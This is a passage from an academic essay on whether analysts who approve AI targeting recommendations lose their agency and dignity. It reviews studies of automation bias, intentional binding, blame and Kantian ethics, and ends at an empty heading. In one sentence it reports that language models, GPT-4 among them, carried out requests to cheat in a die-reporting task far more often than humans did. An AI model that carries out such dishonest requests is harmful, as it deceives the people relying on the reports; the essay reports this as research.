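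The share of outputs that a reviewer changes is a misleading figure, as a short calculation shows. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong ones she rejects, and *r* the share of right ones she rejects. The share of outputs changed is then *ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*. When *e* is 0.1, *r* counts nine times as much as *w*, so the easiest way for her to raise the figure is to reject correct recommendations.

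The difference between the rejection rates, *w* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's index, avoids this problem. It is 1 for a reviewer who rejects all the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones, and it averages 0 for anyone whose rejections have nothing to do with whether a recommendation is wrong. The die therefore averages 0, and the hurried reviewer scores only slightly higher.

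The random reviewer stops ten mistaken strikes, twice as many as the hurried reviewer, and the people in those ten houses are alive because of her. Yet it would be very odd to say that she judged any of their cases. A person can therefore affect the outcome without making a decision of her own.

The hurried reviewer lets through 95 wrong recommendations and blocks nine right ones, making 104 mistakes, whereas the software alone would have made 100. Her review might still be worthwhile if bombing the wrong house is much worse than sparing the right one. But that would be a reason for more refusals, which could be made at random, and it would not make her the person who decides.

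Youden's index, too, can fail to show whether a reviewer used her own judgment. Another reviewer might study every file for as long as she likes and agree with all 1,000 recommendations because she happens to make the same mistakes as the software. She would score zero on both measures, like someone who clicked "approve" 1,000 times without looking, but she isn't an executor, because she did judge, however badly. Conversely, a reviewer could reach 0.55 by copying the verdicts of a second program, and she would then be carrying out that program's decisions. Even the careful reviewer approved 895 recommendations, and the log does not show how many of those she thought about.

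*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests a better record for medicine, one that includes the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If the analyst had to enter her view before seeing the software's result, the record would show whether she had reached the same conclusion independently.

To calculate Youden's index, someone must also find out which recommendations were wrong, and in a war this may never happen. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, mention the practice of assuming that people killed in a strike were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An army that kept its records this way would find very few of the mistakes its reviewers had missed.

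### What people do when a machine contradicts them

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, a task that a fairly junior soldier might do. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

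People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the recommendation came from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

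But changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias, because the advice was right about half the time. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would average 2.5.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had gone to university. In the easier rounds, where a good look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials counted, including those with correct advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group. For trials where the advice was wrong, a statistical model predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The model adjusts for the cadets' much better results in the practice trials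 (77 per cent right against 52).

Kahn and colleagues found that the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, was much more common. This is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In their study, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds had advice from the algorithm, which makes roughly 519 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly every such round, even those in which the algorithm confirmed the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. They also concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

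People sometimes distrust machines, with terrible results. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgment. The crew were not just carrying out a machine's decision, but this did not protect the passengers.

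Holbrook and colleagues found far more deference in a task designed to leave people unsure. Their participants, 135 undergraduates and then 423 Americans online, played the part of someone directing an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, half with a mark for enemies and half with a mark for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which mark it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When the robot's opinion contradicted their first answer, the students changed that answer 58.3 per cent of the time and the online group 67.3 per cent. Across all these disagreements, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the online group.

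The participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They had seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and they were less willing to give up the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy". The robot's script had warned them that it could make mistakes. But they could not look at the picture again and were not told whether their earlier answers were right, so they had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. The students who changed their answers had been less sure at the start (about 49 out of 100) than those who kept them (66). The experiment is good evidence of what people do when they are unsure and cannot check, but weaker evidence about people who can look for themselves. An analyst is in the first situation if the software hides both its evidence and its reasons.

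A change of mind after advice can also be a judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose among five options for trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, ranging from one extreme to the other. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers, in almost the same proportion for the robot (20 of 41) and the person (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answers.

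The cadets who changed their answers may have been persuaded, because each recommendation gave them something to think about. A cadet who changes her answer because fewer people would die has her own reason for doing so, even if the robot pointed it out. In their written explanations, no more than 8 per cent said anything like "just following orders", and several were openly hostile to the robot. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. These explanations are not very strong evidence, because people are often wrong about what changed their minds. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, its robot gave cadets a reason they could weigh, while the robot in the drone experiments gave only a verdict, and counting changed answers does not distinguish between these two kinds of influence.

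### How far the participants resemble trained staff

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for soldiers because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform the identification task differently. The cadets' results count against this. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues did not test whether it did, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which there was public excitement about AI. Cadets also differ from experienced officers, and the cadets in this study volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and with officers at mid-career or later. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests on soldiers, police and medical staff, and say that their own task does not resemble real military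 procedures.

Experiments on medical professionals have less comforting results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. Long experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

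Other medical results are milder. In a simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that they chose the right course of action in 84.0 per cent of assessments when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3 per cent when it was wrong. The drop was largest among early-stage residents, while advanced residents' results stayed fairly steady. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who made much better decisions with correct advice and worse decisions with incorrect advice than they did unaided. Banning the machine would therefore also remove a benefit, because the tendency to go along with it helps people when it is right.

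The radiologists are probably a better guide to how the analyst will behave than the cadets are, even though the cadets are in the military. Targeting software that an army has kept in service will usually have a record of being right, as the mammogram system did after its first ten suggestions, whereas the advice the cadets received was right or wrong at random. The military experiments also made every participant answer before seeing the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. But the analyst sees the score of 91 before she has formed any view of the house.

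## Whether people who follow a machine feel and bear responsibility

Suppose the analyst approves the strike and learns the next day that the man in the house was a schoolteacher. She might feel that she killed him, or that the software did and she only happened to be on shift. Either way, she had influence over his death, because he would be alive if she had rejected the recommendation. Other people may blame her or someone else.

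The responsibility a person feels for carrying out a machine's decision, the influence she had over it and the blame she gets may not match. By Anders's account, Eatherly felt terribly guilty about an attack in which he had little say, while the public insisted that he was innocent. Researchers therefore have to be careful about which of the three they ask about. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, collected judgments of causality, blame and foreseeability about chains of events in which an AI system is involved in a harmful outcome.

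People can also have influence without agency, like the reviewer who saved ten houses by rolling a die.

### Measuring a feeling

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of being the author of an act. Researchers can measure it by asking people how responsible they felt, or how strongly they felt that they caused something, but people have reasons not to answer candidly. For example, someone who has just hurt a stranger may prefer to say that she had no choice.

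The usual alternative to self-report is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and his colleagues described in 2002. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key on purpose than when somebody else pushed their finger down. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants who want to appear less responsible are unlikely to know whether to give a shorter or longer estimate.

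Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also judge the delay between a button press and its effect as shorter when a machine presses the button, and concluded that perceiving cause and effect produces the shortening. If he is right, a longer estimate might show only that someone perceived a weaker causal link, not that they felt less like the author of the action.

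Some evidence suggests that binding also depends on the outcome. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, people acting under orders showed a stronger implicit sense of agency when the outcome was good than when it was bad. Their own reports of agency depended only on whether they were obeying orders. Since a good outcome does not give people more choice about obeying, binding seems to reflect something besides freedom of choice. It is safest to collect both binding and self-reports, as Mariano et al. (2026) did with 70 adults who switched on a lightbulb in virtual reality.

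### Hurting someone under orders

Stanley Milgram showed in the 1960s that many people would give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to, but the shocks were fake and he did not measure how much control people felt. The best-known experiment on agency and obedience, which Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used real shocks, though it did not involve a machine's advice.

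Female students took part in pairs, taking turns as agent and victim. The agent could earn five pence on each trial by pressing a key that either took five pence from the other woman or gave her a painful shock. She chose freely in one block of 60 trials, and in another an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do each time. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after every key press, and the agent estimated the delay.

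Among the 58 students whose data the researchers kept, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds for free choices and 437 under orders. The estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition where the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down. Orders to do harm and orders to refrain had the same effect, so guilt about a particular shock does not explain the result.

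In a second experiment, 20 students gave similar estimates and also rated their responsibility directly. They rated it at 87 per cent when they chose freely, 35 per cent when they obeyed and 18 per cent when someone else moved their finger, so they did not regard obeying as the same as being physically moved. Electrical recordings also showed a weaker brain response to the tone when they followed orders.

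Free choice always came before orders in the experiment, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference. *Only giving orders?*, a follow-up from 2018, again found longer estimates under orders. It also found that people giving the orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. Apparently both commander and subordinate can lose the feeling of authorship, rather than the commander gaining what the subordinate loses.

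Soldiers may respond differently from students. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the shock experiment with 38 junior officer cadets and 39 civilian students. The civilians' estimates, measured in standard deviations from each person's own average, rose from −0.17 under free choice to 0.11 under orders. The cadets' estimates did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

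Caspar and colleagues concluded that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency even when choosing freely, since their free-choice estimates averaged −0.03. Another natural reading is that the cadets kept their sense of agency under orders. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but each score is relative to the cadet's own average, so the scores cannot directly show that cadets feel less agency than civilians do.

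A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets, like civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses personal accountability, may restore the sense of agency that life in a hierarchy reduces. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and the senior cadets' free-choice estimates differed significantly from the privates' but not from the junior cadets'.

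If the suggestion is right, the analyst's rank and training might affect how she experiences her work as much as the software does. Her case also differs from all of these because the software recommends, and nobody orders her to agree.

### Letting the machine do more

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a flight simulator to study a situation closer to the analyst's. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert pilots, watched an aircraft follow its path until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it and engaging it, and the researchers varied how much of this the computer did.

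| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the engagement and a message showing whether the conflict was resolved. After nine trials at each level of automation, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. As automation increased, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell, with statistically significant changes at every step.

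At the first three levels (the analyst is at the third), the participant pressed the same button just before the same kind of result, but she felt less like the author of the manoeuvre when the computer had done more beforehand. Controlling only the last stage of a decision evidently doesn't feel like controlling every stage, which supports splitting a decision into stages, as the case of the house required.

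The experiment had only thirteen participants, however, and the effect on time estimates disappeared at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues also report a very strong correlation between the two measures (−0.84 on average), which they take as support for using binding to measure agency. But they calculated it for each person from only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, concludes that automation weakened both people's perception of the causal link and their sense of responsibility for the result, so the experiment does not settle the dispute about binding.

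The results on the two measures were more complicated when the decision was a moral one. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to bystanders. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

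The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI, but their implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult cases. These results are compatible because the first concerns the presence of an AI and the second concerns the kind of case. A hard moral choice can therefore strengthen one sign of authorship while an adviser weakens another. Reported responsibility fell even with the conservative AI, which a wish to pass on the blame for an attack would not easily explain.

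### Cheating through a machine

People who feel less responsible might also behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 people ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying.

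When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to have a simple program report for them. About 75 per cent of those who wrote explicit rules for it, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3", asked for honest reports. This fell to about 50 per cent among people who chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, and to about 15 per cent among those who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar.

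The figure for the dial is a little unfair because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported numbers themselves, and their main findings held.

They argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it or spelling it out. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but delegation makes it easier to ignore. The experiments show the change in behaviour much more clearly than the change in feeling. The researchers asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* offers some support for a link between delegation and responsibility.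 In its experiment, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the recipient, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it.

These participants were not executors, because they gave the machine its instructions. They are more like the analyst's commander, who might lower the software's threshold score for proposing a house from 90 to 70 without ever having to say that he was willing to bomb more of the wrong houses.

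Köbis and colleagues hired people to carry out other participants' written requests and paid them to comply. Across two tasks, these human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while four language models of the time, including GPT-4, carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. A person at the end of a chain of instructions can still judge what she is asked to do, at least when the request is as easy to understand as "always report six".

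### Blame for the nearest person

People who feel less responsible can still be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained from the core. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

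The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water in the system. So they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found faults throughout the plant's management, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish points out that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error. This usage leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite repeated trouble with the clogged pipe.

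Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. They had a great deal of influence, since turning off the pumps made the accident much worse, but they lacked the information to use it well. Anyone who asks only whether the operators caused the damage will find that they did, and may not ask who left them without a water gauge. The same could happen to the analyst. The log records her name and the time of her approval, while the choice to give her thirty seconds may be in a contract that no journalist sees.

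Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly, but the press reported a "computer mistake". Elish notes that the public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. How much blame an operator gets may therefore depend on how soon the public hears about an accident, which has nothing to do with what the operator did.

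Elish worries about people who get too much blame and Anders worried about a man who got too little, but both can be right, because a person can be answerable for her own part without answering for everyone else's. The analyst should have to explain why she approved the strike after one look at a photograph, and a large part of an honest answer may be that she had only thirty seconds.

### What a weaker feeling is evidence of

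The feeling of agency does not reliably track the capacity for it, so these experiments do not prove that people who follow machines lose their agency.

A person's sense of agency can be weak even when she is plainly using her own judgment. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, reports that officer cadets who disobeyed orders had a lower implicit sense of agency than civilians who disobeyed, even when the cadets did so for another person's benefit. A cadet who defies an order for someone else's sake is surely acting for her own reasons.

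People can also feel that they chose things they did not choose. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, participants shared control of a cursor with a confederate who secretly forced it to stop at particular pictures. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the picture's name just beforehand. An analyst who approves 950 recommendations in a shift and rejects ten could likewise feel that she had been in charge throughout.

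Caspar and colleagues thought their 2016 results might reflect a real change in how people experience acting under orders, which would make "only obeying orders" more than an excuse invented afterwards. But they denied that this justified the defence, because society can still expect people to resist doing evil, however little control they feel at the time. They suggested that the law might focus more on those who give the orders.

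A weaker sense of agency still matters because it can accompany a real loss of control, as it did in the flight simulator, where the researchers had taken stages of the decision away from the participants. If the analysts' ratings dropped after their unit installed new software, that would be a good reason to check how many cases they handle and what they can see. The feeling may also affect how people act. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* raises the possibility that a sense of agency that survives under orders helps protect people against obeying when they shouldn't. If something similar holds when people follow machines, an analyst who no longer feels that a strike is their own act may look less carefully at the next photograph.

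Berberian and colleagues hoped their work would help designers increase operators' feeling of control. In an aircraft this may be sensible, but an army could pursue it badly by having the analyst turn a key for each strike and read the target's name aloud, without showing her any more of the video or giving her more time. She might then feel fully responsible for the schoolteacher's death and accept the blame for it, even though she was no better able to judge his case than before.

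## Why losing the decision might injure the dignity of the person who acts

An army that made the analyst feel responsible without letting her judge would leave her worse off, because she would feel guilty about a choice she never really made. But dull and badly paid jobs also leave people worse off, and that alone does not injure their dignity. Step 4 of the argument is that using someone as an executor in a grave act is contrary to her dignity. Defending this step requires a reason that applies to the analyst and not just to the man in the house.

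Work by philosophers and lawyers suggests at least four reasons why losing the decision might injure a person's dignity. These concern the use of people as means, responsibility, the decay of moral skill, and the difference between acting and being looked after.

### Using a person as a means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". By "humanity" he roughly means the capacity to set one's own ends and act for reasons. For Kant, something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. He bases this dignity on autonomy, by which he means the will's capacity to give itself moral laws.

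Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, applies these ideas to machines. She writes that people derive dignity from taking part in making moral rules and freely choosing to be bound by them, and that rational beings can reflect and deliberate before they act. One can build an argument about the executor from these premises:

1. A person's dignity rests on her capacity to govern herself by reasons.
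2. Treating her as an end requires treating that capacity as something that matters.
3. An institution that uses her only to carry out a machine's outputs has no use for that capacity.
4. So the institution treats her merely as a means, which is contrary to her dignity.

Ulgen does not draw this conclusion. She is mainly concerned with the people whom autonomous weapons would kill, and she argues that an army that replaces its combatants with machines preserves their dignity and even raises it above the target's. But those combatants have left the battlefield, while the executor still carries out the machine's decisions. Ulgen also describes remote pilots and commanders as immune from rational and ethical decisions about killing, which seems to be a loss for them on her own premises.

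The conclusion is about the treatment that the analyst's worth requires, and an institution can deny her that treatment even if, as one might object, nobody can lose her dignity. Ulgen herself stresses that Kant's ethics depends on the *capacity* for rational conduct, not on actual rational conduct. The analyst has this capacity even when she is asleep, and she still has it after approving 960 houses.

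The move from premise 3 to the conclusion is much weaker. We use other people as means all the time, and Kant only forbids using them *merely* as means. Someone who hires a typist has no use for her opinion of the letter, but this does not violate her dignity.

Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender cannot consent to this plan, because it works only if he does not know about it. Under the test that the philosopher Onora O'Neill draws from this example, we use people as mere means when we involve them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. An analyst who volunteered, knowing exactly what the work was, seems to be in the typist's position.

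But suppose the law requires a person to decide on every strike. The army tells the analyst that the decisions will be hers, then sends her cases too quickly for her to judge them. A machine could send the signal to the aircraft just as well, but the army needs her signature so that it can tell a court that a person decided. She could not have agreed to this plan, because it depends on her and everyone else mistaking her approval for a judgment. The army is exploiting the fact that she can judge while making sure that she doesn't. This is much closer to the lender's case.

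Kant's command also covers how we treat ourselves, so he might think that a fully informed volunteer does wrong by accepting the job. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he mocked people who let a book replace their understanding and a pastor replace their conscience. Yet he also wrote there that some public business requires people to behave passively, as parts of a mechanism, and that an officer on duty must obey an order, though he may criticise it in print later. So Kant did not think that carrying out someone else's decision was always beneath a person's dignity. This does not settle whether a machine's output deserves the same deference as a superior's order.

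### Reporting what one has not endorsed

Suppose a program recommends a four-year prison sentence, and four years is the correct sentence. One judge reads the file, listens to the defendant, concludes that four years is right, and announces it. Another judge announces the same sentence without opening the file.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something has still gone wrong in the second courtroom. A person who reports an AI's conclusion without endorsing it fails "to adopt the stance of a moral agent". Somebody has to take responsibility for applying the recommendation to this defendant, knowing what it will mean for his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It differs from accountability for mistakes, since there is no mistake here and everyone knows which judge announced the sentence.

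Much of her paper is about what the defendant is denied, which she describes as recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to someone simply as a person. But she also argues that outsourcing grave decisions degrades the people who outsource them. Her argument about them runs roughly as follows:

1. A life worthy of human dignity includes taking effective responsibility for oneself and one's society.
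2. People who merely report decisions they have not endorsed do not take this responsibility.
3. When this becomes normal for grave decisions, people come to see themselves as having nothing to contribute, and their capacity for moral agency declines.
4. So the practice degrades their dignity.

She takes "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and think their contribution does not matter. This could happen in a court. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has a chance to ask whether the law should exist. If a program correctly predicts the sentence that judges would give under current law, and the judge only reads it out, she loses that chance. Susienka mentions people who refused to comply with the Fugitive Slave Act, an American law that required the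 return of people who had escaped from slavery. Even if a program had perfectly predicted what that law required, people would still have had to decide whether to obey it.

The argument holds even if the machine is right, unlike many other complaints about automation. It also applies to the analyst who has good reason to trust the software in general but has formed no view about the house. Susienka requires the person who acts to endorse the particular judgment, so a good track record would not be enough for her.

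It is harder to show that premise 2 involves an injury. The judge who never opened the file seems negligent, and if anyone has a complaint, it is the defendant. The judge may be living less well than her dignity calls for, but nobody else has wronged her. It would be different if a court administrator had given her ninety cases a day. Susienka touches on this when she says that replacing doctors and judges with AI, or heavily incentivising them to rely on it, demeans the value of their roles. To support step 4, her argument needs a further premise, that someone else arranged for the person to carry out the decision without endorsing it.

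This premise also helps answer the objection that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of agency. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Brownsword considers Diana, an imaginary sales representative who relies on a digital assistant to organise her life. He thinks that people express their dignity when they freely try to do the right thing for the right reason. Diana can therefore use the assistant as a "critical friend" on moral questions, but habitually leaving those questions to it could threaten her dignity, even if she freely chooses to do so and its answers are correct.

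This reply works better against a habit of letting machines decide than against a single choice to do so. Someone who knows she judges badly when angry, and lets a program settle a quarrel for her, has made a sensible judgment about herself. Saxon cites Dan Zupan, who similarly suggests that people who suspend their private judgment on the battlefield may be showing moral humility, because they recognise that they could be mistaken.

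The objection is a good defence of the commander's agency but a weak one of the analyst's, because she did not delegate anything. Her commander had already delegated the choice of houses by adopting the software before she took the job. Accepting such a job is a free choice, but it differs from Diana's because Diana can overrule her assistant whenever she likes and get rid of it next week.

Susienka does not apply her argument to weapons, because combat often leaves people too little time to take back control and because her cases involve duties that come from an existing relationship, such as a doctor's duties to a patient. The analyst has no such relationship with the man in the house. This weakens the comparison between the man and a patient, but none of the premises about the decision-maker involves a relationship with the person affected. Her point about time does not fit this case,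 because the house could not move and the army chose the thirty seconds.

If we extend the argument, "bearing the weight" has to mean more than feeling it. Susienka is surely right that we should feel something when we make a life-changing decision about another person, but the analyst could feel terrible about every strike and still be reporting decisions she had not made.

Susienka concedes that delegation may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She asks us to recognise the loss in these cases and try to limit it. Step 5 allows for such cases.

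### Moral skill without practice

The harm Susienka describes grows with time, because people who never take responsibility get worse at it. Several writers have made this the whole of their case:

1. Human dignity requires us to protect people's capacity for moral judgment.
2. People develop and keep this capacity by exercising it.
3. Delegating grave decisions to machines takes away occasions to exercise it.
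4. So delegation gradually damages something that dignity requires us to protect.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave premise 2 its best-known defence in a 2015 paper on moral deskilling. She took the idea that machines had deskilled craftsmen and applied it to moral character. Following Aristotle, she argued that people become just or brave by practising in situations that call for justice or courage, until they can see what a new situation demands. If technology removes those situations, people may never acquire the skill. Military robots were one of her examples. She thought the loss was avoidable because technology could also be designed to give people more moral practice.

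Saxon applies much the same idea to war. He thinks the speed of autonomous weapons threatens dignity more than their autonomy does. Sound judgment comes from reflecting on one's own experiences and other people's, and machines that fight in microseconds leave no time for this. Soldiers will therefore develop less judgment, and those who already have it will have fewer chances to use it. He expects many soldiers and commanders to become "mere adjuncts to the software". They could study the records after a battle, but Saxon thinks these would convey little of the thinking behind a human decision.

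In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz describes a different way to lose the skill. She starts from what Günther Anders called Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with the perfectible things they have made. She argues that people who work inside a fast digital system begin to approach ethics in the system's terms, as a problem to solve quickly by calculation.

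One of Schwarz's examples is the "ethical governor", a program proposed by the roboticist Ron Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam. It checks a possible attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and shows the operator whether permission to fire is granted or denied. The operator can click for an explanation and can override the program if a second operator agrees. Schwarz objects that the program could not warn the operators if the system had mistaken a fighter who was disarming for a legitimate target, or if someone had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. After a year of using this display, an operator might think that the moral question is simply whether permission is granted.

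Vallor and Schwarz would therefore recommend different remedies. If Vallor is right that moral skill fades without practice, regular unaided work should help to keep it. If Schwarz is right, the operator gets plenty of practice at the wrong thing, and more hours at the same screen would make the operator worse. Schwarz argues partly by analogy with phone alerts and video games, and acknowledges that military interfaces have been studied too little. The experiments in which people kept making a biased program's errors after it was removed give her some support, but those people were classifying images, not making moral decisions.

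Even if premises 2 and 3 are true, it is unclear why the damage injures *dignity*. Saxon calls the transfer of responsibility to machines an "unacceptable surrender of human dignity", but in a note to that sentence he cites George Kateb's view that human beings can never forfeit their dignity. He could easily reword the claim, because people can lose some of their judgment without losing any of their worth. But then the loss looks like other work injuries. A factory that damages its workers' hearing wrongs them, and we can explain why without appealing to dignity.

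The argument also has little bearing on any particular strike. Suppose the army has its analysts judge cases unaided every Monday and approve recommendations blindly for the rest of the week. If the Monday work kept their judgment sharp, nobody could object to Tuesday's strikes on grounds of lost skill. Nor could anyone object on those grounds on behalf of an analyst who was retiring on Wednesday. Step 4 is about what it is to use someone as an executor in a grave act, whereas this argument is about the effects of doing so for years.

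The argument from lost skill is even weaker when the person chose the job, because people may give up a skill if they want to, just as they may stop playing the piano. An analyst could complain if nobody had warned her that the job might dull her judgment, but her complaint would be about the lack of warning. Her need for practice is also a poor reason to let her make life-and-death decisions that a machine would make better, since she can practise on simulated cases.

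### Relief from terrible choices

Some people would be glad to lose decisions like the analyst's. Saxon accepts that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers from choosing when every option is bad, and could reduce both the painful memories that follow and the violent excesses that trauma often causes. But he argues that dignity is more than the absence of suffering, and that reflecting on our actions is an important part of human life. He also suggests that painful memories may help prevent wars, citing Japanese veterans who said their generation's experiences had kept the country pacifist since 1945.

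The veterans may be right, but it would be odd to use their argument to defend dignity. Doing so comes close to arguing that soldiers should suffer because their suffering is useful to everybody else, and Kant would have objected that this treats them merely as a means.

A better reply is that executors get very little relief. In 2020, Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals without enough ventilators should let a triage committee decide which patients get them, partly to protect the doctors at the bedside. Those doctors give up the decision, and everyone knows the committee made it. The analyst also gives up the decision, but she still has to approve the strike, her name is in the log, and she may remember the photograph for the rest of her life.

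The prospect of relief is therefore a reason to openly take the whole task away from the analyst, not to make her an executor. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that the argument about executors would keep people in charge of weapons. If the only injury lies in acting without judging, an army could end it by removing the analyst and connecting the software directly to the aircraft.

### Being looked after

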